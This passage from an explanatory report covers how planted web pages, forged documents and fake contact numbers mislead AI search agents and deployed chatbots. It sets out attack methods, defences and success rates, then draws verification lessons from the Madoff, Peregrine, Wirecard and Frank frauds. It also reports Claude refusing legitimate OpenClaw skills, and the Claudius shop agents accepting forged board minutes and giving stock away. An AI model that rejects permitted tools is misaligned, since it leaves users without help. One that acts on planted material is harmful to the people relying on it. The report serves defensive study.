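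The researchers tested three models on 100 questions from each benchmark, with three clean runs and three manipulated ones per question. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for search, had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0%. In one pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, apparently because Gemini 3 Flash used some of the neighbouring facts as clues.

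The glove supplier could exploit this weakness if it held a genuine certificate for a different factory. Every page about that certificate would be true, and several might come from independent sources, including the issuer. The agent would have to notice that none of them was about the factory that makes the gloves.

### What the defences achieved

In most of these studies, the researchers also tried at least one defence. The table shows how often agents gave the attacker's answer, with a range for each study that covered several models.

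| Experiment | Defence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Prompt requiring two or three independent sources | 17–31% | 6–25% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Prompt to verify important claims | 60–76% | 37–57% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Second agent that checks the finished report | 60–76% | 20–58% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Both of these | 60–76% | 15–62% |
| *Lazy Grounding* | Prompt to match evidence to the exact question | 20.7% | 14.3% |

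The prompt in SearchGEO also ranked types of source by reliability and warned that any web page could be hostile. It reduced the attacks' overall success rate on all three models tested, but synthetic consensus and citation chains appear to meet its requirement for two or three independent sources. On Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of synthetic consensus fell from 72.7% to 54.5%, while that of citation chains rose from 65.9% to 68.2%, a difference of one question. Citation chains became less effective on the other two models but still succeeded in 25% and 45.5% of cases.

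Milder warnings helped less. Dong and colleagues found that reminding agents about unreliable websites was largely ineffective. Shah and Ozgur did not test a defence as such, but GPT-5's accuracy collapsed even though their standard prompt told agents to be sceptical and to compare several sources.

Checking a finished report helped some models a great deal, but the checking agent searches the same manipulated web and may find the planted documents again. With Intern-S1-Pro, using both defences left adoption at 62%, slightly worse than using either one alone.

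The models could often recognise the false material. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools had each judged it misleading. Those five included all three models that later ran the research systems and adopted the documents' conclusions. The models had verified the documents as a separate task, and the systems did not reliably do so while researching something else.

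Dong and colleagues added a separate verification step, in which GPT-4.1-mini screened each page before the agent saw it. This roughly halved the attack's success rate, although the screen caught only 44% of the planted pages. Most of the pages it caught were not well disguised, so a careful attacker would probably get more past it.

Zhang and colleagues tried statistical tests for unnatural text, but the planted text was more fluent than the genuine forum posts, so removing awkward text would have discarded genuine posts instead. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because a manipulated report closely resembled the clean report on the same question. Blocking eight sites that carry user-generated content stops this particular attack. On Co-STORM, it lowered an automated quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers warn that the score is not very sensitive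 to the loss of first-hand experience from ordinary people. Such a blocklist would not include the glove supplier's own website or a trade magazine.

An agent's rating of its own answer is also a poor safeguard. When attacks succeeded on SearchGEO's consumer technology questions, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average. A separate model that did not know about the attacks rated the same answers at 0.30.

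### Rejecting real tools and accepting invented ones

A defence that makes agents more suspicious can also make them reject genuine things. Chen and colleagues examined this with agent skills, add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend skills for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in ten high-stakes situations such as running a payroll.

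With no planted pages in the search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases. In eight of them it rejected OpenClaw or its skills, although both were legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer every time. The researchers then planted three agreeing pages about a skill that didn't exist. Claude rejected the skill in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten and supplied the command to install it.

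GPT-5.4-mini's resistance in one area did not carry over to another. It was one of the safest models on SearchGEO's main questions, but it accepted 17 of 18 invented skills in a further test across three systems. The larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

Claude's false rejections depended on the stakes of the task. In four of the situations, Chen and colleagues changed the task so the skill only read information, for example by summarising flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw, but still gave no useful answer in three of the four. Claude made no false rejections in small checks on another assistant and on ordinary developer tools, so the problem may have been specific to OpenClaw.

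These results make Claude's 0.0% on the main questions harder to interpret. Every brand the planted pages promoted was invented, so a model that refused to recommend any unfamiliar brand would have scored perfectly. The test would have needed some genuine new brands, supported by the same kind of pages, to distinguish good judgement from general suspicion. The difference matters to the clinic because an agent that avoids fake suppliers by rejecting every small one is not much use.

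### Why the rates cannot be ranked

A model can look safe in one of these experiments and easily misled in another. One false page lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 47 percentage points in *Synthetic Web*, but GPT-5 gave the harmful answer in only 5% of SafeSearch cases when it made its own searches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recommended the brand in 9% of SearchGEO's synthetic-consensus cases, but adopted 60% to 65% of the false conclusions in Zhu and colleagues' experiment when it had up to three documents. The experiments differed in how planted material reached the agent and in what counted as failure.

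| Experiment | How often planted material reached the agent | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Always, in the first search | Recommending an invented brand or service |
| Shah and Ozgur | Always, at the top of the first search | Any wrong answer |
| Dong and colleagues | Always, if the agent searched | A specific harmful result |
| Zhu and colleagues | In 72–98% of tasks | Endorsing a false conclusion |
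| Zhang and colleagues | In 57–76% of runs | Naming an invented product or business |

The assumption about placement can change a rate considerably. SearchGEO's 77% for Gemini 3 Flash requires all three planted pages to appear. Suppose instead that each page appears with probability *q*, independently of the others. Using the measured rates for one, two and three pages, and zero for none, the expected success rate is

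$$3q(1-q)^2(0.39)+3q^2(1-q)(0.55)+q^3(0.77).$$

This gives 52% if each page has a 60% chance of appearing, and 21% if each has a 20% chance. The higher figures are more realistic for the glove supplier because its pages would have little competition.

The models tested also go out of date quickly. The newest in these experiments came out in spring 2026, and several, including all those in *Synthetic Web*, are much older. Later models may well do better, but general ability has not reliably predicted resistance to manipulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 18 SearchGEO cases that the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash passed, and Zhu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its resistance to false documents. The somewhat newer GPT-5.6 Sol also did badly in *Cognitive Bias Signatures*.

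An attack's success rate also depends on the software the model runs in. When Chen and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw's standard set-up, with the same planted pages, the success rate of forged authority rose from 27% to 59%. The same set-up made DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 more resistant to forged authority. The researchers did not determine which part of the software caused these changes.

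## Manipulated answers from deployed AI products

Outside the laboratory, nobody controls which pages an AI product finds, and researchers can seldom compare its answer with one produced without the planted pages. The evidence comes from demonstrations, in which someone publishes a falsehood and checks whether the product repeats it; audits, which put many questions to a product and count the bad answers; and investigations of criminal campaigns. Many of the people doing this work also sell products or services to counter the manipulation.

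### One page about hot dogs

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It named him the champion, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the article took him 20 minutes. By the next day, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were repeating the claim.

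One page was enough to manipulate the answers. Germain planted nothing to back it up, and his site gets little traffic, as he explained in Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the subject helped, because hardly anyone searches for it and it is therefore easy to dominate. The glove supplier's certificate is just as obscure, but the clinic told its agent to buy only if the certificate was real. The hot-dog test can't show whether one page would satisfy an agent that looked for a second.

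Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that the company calls this a clarification of rules it already enforced. If so, the rules were in force when Germain's page got past them. Ticong adds that the BBC found similar tactics around medical supplements and retirement finance, where a false answer could do real damage.

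Demonstrations like this one rarely include a baseline, though AI products also make mistakes when nobody has planted anything. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test with an invented brand, Xarumei. Before planting any stories, Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, asked several products about the brand. Some questions assumed events that had never happened, such as a surge in Black Friday sales. The two ChatGPT models each answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions correctly. Perplexity failed about 40% of them, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. If a story had already been planted, a tester might have blamed it for some of those errors.

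Answers also change between attempts. ConsumerAffairs reported in September 2026 that the marketing agency Fractl had got AI models to recommend a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs. When Fractl repeated a question, however, about half of the suggested brands changed, so a screenshot of one bad answer is weak evidence of what other users see. The article advises shoppers to check a company's digital footprint, its customer reviews and independent sources. This would probably have exposed Germain's single page, but planted corroboration is designed to pass such checks.

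### Where chatbots send shoppers

In September 2026, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Podqi has an interest in high figures because it sells software that finds counterfeits and impersonators for brands (Comcast, *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion*).

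Podqi's definition of a risky site included shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. An abandoned domain deceives nobody yet, but a fraudster could take it over later and benefit from the recommendation. Podqi also counted every mention of a risky site, even in a warning. Of the answers that mentioned a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment, and 9% warned against it. About 9% of all answers mentioned a risky site, so roughly 5% recommended one.

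The rate also depended on the question. Risky sites appeared in 16% of answers to questions about regional shops or international delivery. Searches for well-known brands brought up risky sites about half as often as searches for small ones. Sometimes the chatbots invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. A different mix of questions could have noticeably raised or lowered Podqi's total without any change in the chatbots.

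The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds. Better filtering, changes on the web or ordinary variation could explain the drop, but two rounds in one month are too few to tell. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) attributes a higher figure to Podqi, with over 18% of answers pointing to "fraudulent or invalid" websites. A broader definition might explain the difference, but the 9% figure already includes dead domains, so it isn't obvious what the additional sites would be.

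Gemini's rate was low even though Gemini models were among the most easily misled in Chen and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the experiment always gave the model the planted pages, whereas a shopper's question first goes through Google's live search, which could remove many scam shops before they reach Gemini.

The audit counted the shops that answers led to but didn't identify what led the chatbot to name them. Some of those shops may have had planted reviews or directory entries, but a convincing website might have been enough. Podqi also wrote the questions, so its figures don't measure how many real shoppers followed a bad link or lost money.

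Android Authority describes cloned shops that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found in ChatGPT's shopping results. People who ordered from them lost money and exposed their payment details. One of the cloned brands was Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer that went into administration in January 2026 and became part of Next. Shoppers kept looking for its old website, and fraudsters set up a fake one, which had less competition because Russell & Bromley was no longer a separate retailer.

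### False support numbers

The criminal campaign most like the glove supplier's scheme involved airline phone numbers. In December, the security company Aurascape (2025) reported what it believes was the first real-world campaign to make AI products recommend scammers' numbers as official ones. The attackers had posted the numbers on hacked government and university websites, popular blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. Gizmodo names Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the products at risk. Aurascape sells AI security, so it too gains from alarm about such attacks.

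A traveller who searched for one of these numbers to confirm it could have found it on several kinds of site, including some on government or university domains. Chen and colleagues had assumed that attackers do not control such domains, which was too optimistic for this campaign.

Still, the number of pages doesn't prove that the attackers were trying to simulate agreement. They may simply have wanted more chances of being found. If each page has a 5% chance of turning up in a search, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* pages turns up is

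$$1-(1-0.05)^n ,$$

which is 5% for one page and 64% for twenty. Planting twenty pages would then make sense even if the product needed to see only one. To find out whether agreement mattered, investigators would have to compare answers based on one planted page with answers based on several.

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) reported another such campaign in September. Israeli researchers had found criminals getting false phone numbers, email addresses and links into AI systems' answers, in an operation known as Dark Sourcery. Several false contact details help a fraudster because a cautious customer who emails to check the phone number may get a reassuring reply from the fraudster.

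Investigators can discover these campaigns only when the planted details leave a trace, most obviously in an answer. If an attacker seeds a hundred pages and no product picks them up, investigators may have nothing to notice. They therefore can't tell from the known cases what share of attempts succeed. They also can't tell from a false phone number in an answer how many people called it, or how many callers paid.

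### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree most about the Pravda network, a political campaign of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's report on the network, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), so a search can return many of its sites that all repeat a single source.

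NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites and data on false claims, tested whether ten chatbots would repeat 15 false stories that the network had spread, The Decoder reports. NewsGuard normally asks about each story in three ways, with a neutral question, a question that presumes the story is true, and a request to write something promoting it. According to Gizmodo, the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest. Seven of the ten chatbots cited articles from the network.

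Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far lower rates when they tested four chatbots. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. Some of their questions came from NewsGuard, including "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which produced no references to the network, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). They conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly in "data voids", topics on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing.

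A data void can make the choice of questions decisive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chatbot repeats the falsehood in 50% of answers about stories that only the network covers, and in 2% of answers about stories that reliable outlets cover too. If a fraction *x* of the questions falls in the void, the overall rate is

$$0.50x+0.02(1-x) .$$

The same chatbot would repeat falsehoods 33% of the time if 65% of the questions were in the void, but 5% of the time if only 6% were. NewsGuard chose only stories that the network had already spread, and its method includes prompts that invite the falsehood. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary question about Ukraine gets a false answer. The actual audits also used different chatbots at different times, so the mix of questions may not explain the whole difference between their results.

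The void explanation offers limited reassurance, because anyone who invents a story also creates a void around it. Reliable outlets have had no reason to write about something that didn't happen. Lawfare distinguishes between chatbots accidentally picking up widely laundered stories and deliberate attempts to corrupt the chatbots. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but someone planting a story can exploit an existing gap, and the user gets the same false answer.

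The disagreement is sharper over "grooming", the idea that the network aims to get its articles into AI training data. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of this in what they call a small-scale analysis. Six months later, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reported Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training, and some signs that models had absorbed them. This makes grooming more plausible than it was in 2025, but it doesn't establish that the articles changed many answers, because models trained on such a large archive see a great deal of false material and also see it contradicted.

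The network's claims also spread through sites that people trust more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's domains among Wikipedia's source links and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. An agent that reads one of these claims on Wikipedia would have to follow the footnote to learn where it came from. It is unclear whether the network needs so many sites, because a single article might be enough when few other sources cover a topic. Repeating the audits with all but one of the network's sites blocked could test this.

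### Forged papers in a newsroom shop

An agent may also receive planted documents directly. In December 2025 Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* described a trial in which Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let an AI agent, Claudius, run a vending machine in the paper's newsroom. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with staff by chat. After journalists persuaded it to give goods away, the companies added a second agent to supervise it as chief executive.

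A reporter then gave Claudius a document that purported to show the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She also gave it minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's approval powers and stopped all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them, and made everything free again.

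This was planted corroboration on a small scale. The company document made the board's decision look reasonable, and the minutes applied the company's supposed mission to pricing, but one person had supplied both. But the documents may not have been necessary. Claudius had already dropped its prices once in response to persistent argument, and nobody ran the trial again with only one document or none. Anthropic had also invited the staff to look for weaknesses, so the outcome is weak evidence of how often a shop's customers would try this.

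Claudius could have asked Andon Labs whether the board existed, or looked for the company in Delaware's public register, instead of judging the papers by how well they agreed.

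## Fraud cases in which the verification was faked

Claudius never asked anyone outside the newsroom whether the board in its papers existed. Auditors, regulators and banks have rules that require them to ask such questions, because people forged company papers long before AI agents read them. But such checks failed in four large frauds, where the checkers relied on evidence that the business had supplied or arranged, though it seemed to come from outside.

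### Madoff's missing shares

Bernard Madoff's New York firm told clients that it bought shares in large American companies for them and used options to limit the losses. It bought none. Clients who withdrew money got other clients' deposits, an arrangement called a Ponzi scheme. The SEC's *Complaint* (2009) against Madoff's lieutenant, Frank DiPascali, describes how the firm sent out millions of pages of invented trade confirmations and account statements each year. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American investment firms.)

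DiPascali's staff tried to keep each invented price within the range at which the share had traded that day. Madoff worried that constant profits would look suspicious, particularly after two press articles remarked on them in 2001, so he had DiPascali add some losing trades. The fabricated records matched one another and were consistent with published share prices, but no record of any trade came from outside the firm.

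Madoff's trade confirmations would have been contradicted by an outside record, the Depository Trust Company's count of the shares each American broker holds with it. For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), outside consultants compared the Depository Trust Company (DTC) figures for 26 January 2005 with the confirmations Madoff had sent to a single client fund. The confirmations implied that the fund held 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies. DTC's records showed that Madoff's firm held 90,200, most of which probably belonged to his separate, genuine trading business.

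This comparison would not have settled the matter at once, because DTC's figures left out shares held abroad and Madoff told examiners that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened. But few people traded these shares at those hours, so his excuse would have raised further questions.

SEC staff had several chances to make such a comparison. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) told the Senate what he had found in his investigation as the SEC's Inspector General. In 1992, examiners got DTC's records from Madoff rather than from DTC. A later team drafted a letter asking the brokers' own regulator for trading data but never sent it, because they decided the data would take too long to review. Another team wrote to a bank that Madoff had said cleared his trades. The bank reported no activity in his account for the period, but the official who received the reply did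 not follow up.

In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators his Depository Trust Company account number, but they never checked it. He had assumed they would call on Monday morning and that "this will be over", according to the ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

Madoff's staff had prepared for someone checking his clients' holdings with the Depository Trust Company (DTC). The SEC (2009) accused two of the firm's programmers of generating fake DTC reports along with thousands of pages of other records, and a jury convicted both men in 2014. According to the Department of Justice, their programs also altered account holders' names so that the firm could explain why its clients' shares were missing from DTC's records. A checker who found the shares missing would therefore have had a reason to disregard the finding.

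The incomplete examinations also helped Madoff find new victims. Kotz's office found that he told hesitant investors about them, and some investors were reassured because the SEC had looked and reported no fraud. A note in a purchasing system that another agent has approved the glove supplier could mislead in the same way, unless it records what that agent checked.

### Peregrine's post office box

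Russell Wasendorf owned Peregrine Financial, an American futures broker that was supposed to keep its customers' money in a separate account at U.S. Bank. He claimed the account held more than $200 million. In a complaint against the bank, the CFTC, which regulates US futures trading, put the average balance since May 2005 at about $15.7 million. Wasendorf had taken more than $215 million.

Peregrine's auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, used external confirmation, the standard check in which an auditor asks the bank directly. But she relied on Peregrine's accounting staff to prepare the request and identify the recipient (Finance Magnates, *US authorities ban PFG auditor permanently one year after firm failure*). The envelope they gave her was addressed to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. According to the CFTC (2013), he confirmed the false balance and forged a bank employee's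 signature on the form. The CFTC permanently barred Veraja-Snelling from practising before it as an accountant.

Veraja-Snelling posted the letter herself, so Peregrine's staff could not intercept it on the way. She could have defeated the trick by getting the bank's address from the bank.

In 2012 the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, began using an electronic service that reached banks through contacts the service had verified itself, so Wasendorf could no longer reply in the bank's name. On 9 July, as the authorities closed in, he attempted suicide and left a note admitting the fraud. He was later sentenced to 50 years in prison. Slides by Fox (2012), from the service's vendor, Confirmation.com, give the balance at the end of 2011 as about $6 million, while the supposed bank statement showed $220 million. The vendor has an obvious interest in telling this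 story, but the CFTC's account of the post office box supports the main point.

### Wirecard's trustees

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large revenues from transactions that three partner firms handled for it. Most of the resulting cash supposedly went into bank accounts that a trustee managed for Wirecard. After the *Financial Times* questioned this business, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate.

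KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) traces about €1 billion of supposed payments in 2016–2018 back to balance confirmations, letters from the trustee that gave a total for each account but no individual payments. The figures matched Wirecard's books exactly only because Wirecard's accountants had taken them from those letters. The investigators could match just €85 million of other payments to bank statements, which came from Wirecard's own banking subsidiary.

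KPMG asked for statements from the bank that supposedly held the money but never got them. The trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019 and, according to the information KPMG received, no longer answered the company's requests. A second trustee, which the first had recommended, took over, and the money supposedly moved to two other banks. KPMG saw no evidence that Wirecard had assessed the reliability of either trustee before appointing it.

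Evidence for the new accounts then accumulated. KPMG received electronic copies of account statements, but none mentioned Wirecard. On 4 March 2020 its investigators visited one of the banks, where a branch employee told them the balances belonged to Wirecard. Later that month, Wirecard's auditor, EY, passed on scanned confirmations in the names of both banks.

KPMG still wanted the department that normally handled such requests at each bank to reply to it directly. It had received no replies by the time of its report, and blamed the delay on the coronavirus. It concluded that it could not determine whether the revenues existed. Within a week, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) described the revenues as "verified" to the standard of an annual audit, and listed the trustees' confirmations among the documents supplied. A search agent that read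 only this statement could have thought KPMG's inconclusive investigation was favourable.

In June 2020 the two Philippine banks named in the documents, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard then admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash and half its stated revenues did not exist, and became insolvent (The Irish Times, *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents*, 2022).

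The accountant in that headline, Stephan von Erffa, denied any part in the wider fraud. Police found evidence that in early 2020 he had forged documents about a €50 million payment, supposedly from one of the trustee's accounts, after KPMG asked to see his authorisation for it. Wirecard knew from KPMG's request exactly which document was missing. An agent that asks the glove supplier for "a letter from the issuer dated before March" similarly shows the supplier what it would need to forge.

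More data from the same company didn't solve the problem either. KPMG compared over 200 million transaction records for December 2019 with the partners' statements and found differences of no more than 0.017%. It called this an interim result and had not yet traced the payments or contacted the merchants. Given what Wirecard admitted two months later, the close match is weak evidence that the sales took place.

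### Frank's customer list

Charlie Javice founded Frank, a website that helped American students apply for financial aid. JPMorgan Chase bought it in 2021 for $175 million, mainly to reach its users as future bank customers. Javice claimed that Frank had 4.25 million users, but federal prosecutors later put the true number below 300,000.

Before the purchase, the bank asked for proof. Frank's head of engineering refused to help invent customers, so Javice paid an outside data scientist to generate a list from the records of real ones. She cited privacy and did not give the bank the full list, so an outside data company examined it instead. The company confirmed that the list had more than four million entries, with the expected kinds of personal details. Nobody had asked it to check whether these people existed or had used Frank. The count was accurate, and the bank treated it as confirmation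 of Javice's claim.

After the sale, JPMorgan wanted to write to its new customers. Javice and her colleague Olivier Amar supplied a list based on real students' data they had bought from a marketing firm. According to the bank's lawsuit, only 28% of the 400,000 emails in a test campaign reached an inbox, compared with the bank's usual 99%. A jury convicted Javice and Amar of fraud in March 2025.

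A few phone calls to people on the first list would have shown that they were invented. The second list would have passed that test because most of the students were real, so a checker would have needed to find out whether they had ever used Frank. KPMG had faced the same difficulty at Wirecard. It found 32 of 33 supposed customers in company registers, which established that those companies existed but not that they had sent any payments through Wirecard's partners.

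### Who controls the answer

Each business controlled a different part of the check, and that one part was enough to fake the result. Madoff handed over the supposed DTC records, Peregrine's staff chose where the confirmation letter went, Wirecard chose the trustee, and Javice supplied the data for someone else to count.

The effect on the glove purchase is easy to estimate. Suppose the clinic's agent asks the certificate's issuer about the supplier. As with the register discussed earlier, a real issuer says yes 95% of the time if the certificate exists and 1% of the time if it doesn't. Let *c* be the probability, when the claim is false, that the supplier controls the answer. A yes then has the likelihood ratio

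$$\frac{0.95}{c+(1-c)\times 0.01} .$$

If *c* is zero, the 20% prior rises to 96%, as before. If *c* is 5%, the ratio is 16 and the probability reaches 80%. If *c* is 50%, the ratio is 1.9 and the probability is only 32%. As with agreement between planted pages, the ratio has a ceiling, here 1/*c*, and asking the same contact again does not raise it.

If an agent copies the issuer's address from the supplier's website, a dishonest supplier can set *c* as high as it likes. Finding the address elsewhere takes perhaps one more search, and may add more to the value of the answer than reading any number of extra pages about the gloves.

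### What the professional rules require

International Standard on Auditing 505, which is followed in many countries, requires auditors to "maintain control over external confirmation requests". The auditor has to decide what to ask, choose a suitable person or organisation to ask, address and send the request, and make sure the reply comes directly to the auditor. The standard's guidance suggests testing whether some or all of the addresses are valid before sending the requests. If a reply seems unreliable, the auditor must obtain more evidence. If the client refuses to let the auditor send a request, the auditor must find out why and look for evidence elsewhere.

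For companies listed in the United States, the equivalent rule is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's AS 2310. The current version applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It requires auditors to "maintain control over the confirmation process" and makes them responsible for selecting the items, sending the requests and receiving the responses. For cash, they may instead look directly at records kept by a knowledgeable outside source, for example through a bank's own system. This removes the letter, but it still matters how the auditor reached the system.

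The Wirecard case shows that choosing whom to ask can matter as much as protecting the message. A trustee's letter could be authentic, go directly to the auditor and still reveal nothing about the bank account. The bank had more direct knowledge of the account, so KPMG insisted on hearing from it. For the gloves, the certificate's issuer is a better source than a distributor that says it has seen the certificate.

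Banks follow a related rule when they take on customers. Under Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, they must verify a customer's identity using "reliable, independent source documents, data or information" and take reasonable steps to establish who ultimately owns or controls a company. An agent can likewise check who is behind the sources vouching for the gloves. If the supplier's director also owns the directory or the trade magazine, that source's agreement with the supplier is little evidence.

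But an identity check doesn't establish whether a party's claims are true. Madoff's identity was well known. He had chaired the board of the NASDAQ stock market, and his firm had been registered with the SEC as a broker since 1960. Similarly, confirming the glove supplier's identity would not show whether its certificate existed.

### How fraud examiners look for evidence

Fraud examiners assume that the person they are investigating may have prepared for the usual questions. They find contact details separately, such as from a regulator or a bank's main switchboard, and investigate any phone number on the suspect's documents along with everything else. The consultants who reviewed the SEC's work advised examiners who have no documents from third parties to contact those parties directly about important matters, such as who holds a client's assets.

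They also want examiners to resolve every discrepancy, however small, preferably by asking the outside parties involved. At Wirecard, KPMG found that the confirmed balance for each of the two accounts at one bank was €1,000 lower than the account statement implied. KPMG was told that the trustee had paid in €1,000 of its own money to open each account. This was plausible and could have been true of a real account, but a forger can easily invent a plausible explanation.

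Another practice is to test something the subject did not expect anyone to test. KPMG planned to contact some merchants it had picked deliberately and others it had picked at random. Random choice works well when fakes are common. Suppose Frank's list had contained 300,000 real users and 3.95 million invented ones. Javice would have offered only real users as references. If a fraction *f* of a large list is genuine, *k* random picks are all genuine with probability $f^k$. Here *f* is about 7%, so three random picks would all have been real about once in 2,800 attempts.

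Picking entries at random helps less if fewer of them are fake or if the subject controls the list. If half the entries were real, three random picks would all be real one time in eight, and the agent would miss the fraud. If the glove supplier writes a list of forty customers, all forty could be friends. The agent would do better to choose from shipping records or public hospital contracts that name the supplier.

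Examiners also follow money and goods, because transactions are harder to fake than documents. Madoff's firm put client money into one account at JPMorgan Chase, and none of it reached a trading account. Anyone who traced a deposit would have found that it bought no shares for the client.

But following money for only one step can mislead. In 1992 the SEC acted against two men who had raised money from the public and placed it with Madoff. A court-appointed receiver demanded the money back, and Madoff paid more than $300 million. The investors got their money, which seemed to show that the investments had been real. Kotz found that the SEC seemed not to have considered whether Madoff had taken the money from other clients. A trial order of gloves has the same weakness, since a dishonest supplier could buy a few good boxes from a competitor and relabel them.

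For the clinic's agent, these rules and practices come down to a handful of actions.

| Practice | Action for the glove order |
|---|---|
| Control the request | Find the issuer through the national accreditation body, and have the reply sent to the clinic |
| Look at the outside record | Search the issuer's own register for the company's legal name and the factory's address |
| Identify those who vouch | Look up who owns the distributor, the directory and the magazine |
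| Test the unexpected | Contact hospitals that the supplier didn't offer as references |
| Follow the goods | Have a laboratory test gloves from a later delivery, chosen at random |

The agent should record who supplied each contact and document, so that a person can see which parts of the check the supplier could have influenced. It should not report a certificate as "confirmed" when it has only found a copy.

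### Where the checks fail

A real third party can lie. BDO said that one of its own employees had falsified a Wirecard document, so even a visit to a genuine BDO branch would not necessarily have helped. KPMG's demand for an answer from the responsible department was sensible, because corrupting a central office, or several people in different offices, is usually harder than corrupting one clerk. But it is possible, and if the supplier has bribed whoever edits the issuer's register, the agent will find a false entry that looks exactly like an honest one.

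Many useful records are also closed. Madoff's clients and their auditors could not have obtained the data the consultants used, because only regulators and the institutions that kept it had access. An issuer may refuse to discuss a supplier with a stranger, but the supplier can authorise it to answer the clinic, which is how banks commonly handle requests from auditors. At Frank, an outside company could have contacted a sample of users and told the bank only the totals.

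When an agent can't see a record, it can still check whether the claim is feasible. Several private firms avoided Madoff because his claims failed this test. Employees at one firm worked out that no exchange had enough volume for the options he claimed to trade, and that he could not plausibly have found anyone to trade so many privately. An agent would have similar grounds to doubt a glove supplier that claims to deliver more boxes in a month than its one small factory could make in a year. This test can expose a careless lie, but a modest false claim about a certificate will usually pass.

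Silence is harder to interpret. The coronavirus did delay much office work in early 2020, and honest suppliers also depend on slow issuers. An agent will reject many honest suppliers if it treats every unanswered request as fraud, but taking silence as confirmation would let through anyone whose supposed issuer doesn't exist. Auditors look for other evidence when nobody replies, and the agent could do the same or ask the clinic whether it is willing to wait.

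Checks take time and money, which limits how many are worth making. The SEC team that didn't send its letter was worried about the time needed to read the answer. In the earlier glove example, three agreeing pages left a 22% chance that the certificate doesn't exist. If the clinic would have to throw uncertified gloves away, a check that catches 99% of nonexistent certificates saves about $1,090 on average for a $5,000 order, but only $11 for a $50 order. Searching a register is worthwhile for either order. A phone call by staff may not be worthwhile for the small order, unless many clinics can share the result or unsafe gloves could injure someone.

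These four cases are known because the frauds failed, but verification didn't always expose them. Madoff's clients withdrew more than $6 billion in the last three months of his scheme, and he confessed as the money ran out. Had markets stayed calm, his faked documents might have fooled people for years longer. The record omits schemes that are still fooling people and many small attempts that an ordinary phone call stopped on the first day. The cases therefore can't show how often faked confirmation succeeds, and developers who train agents on them would teach only the methods that people have discovered.

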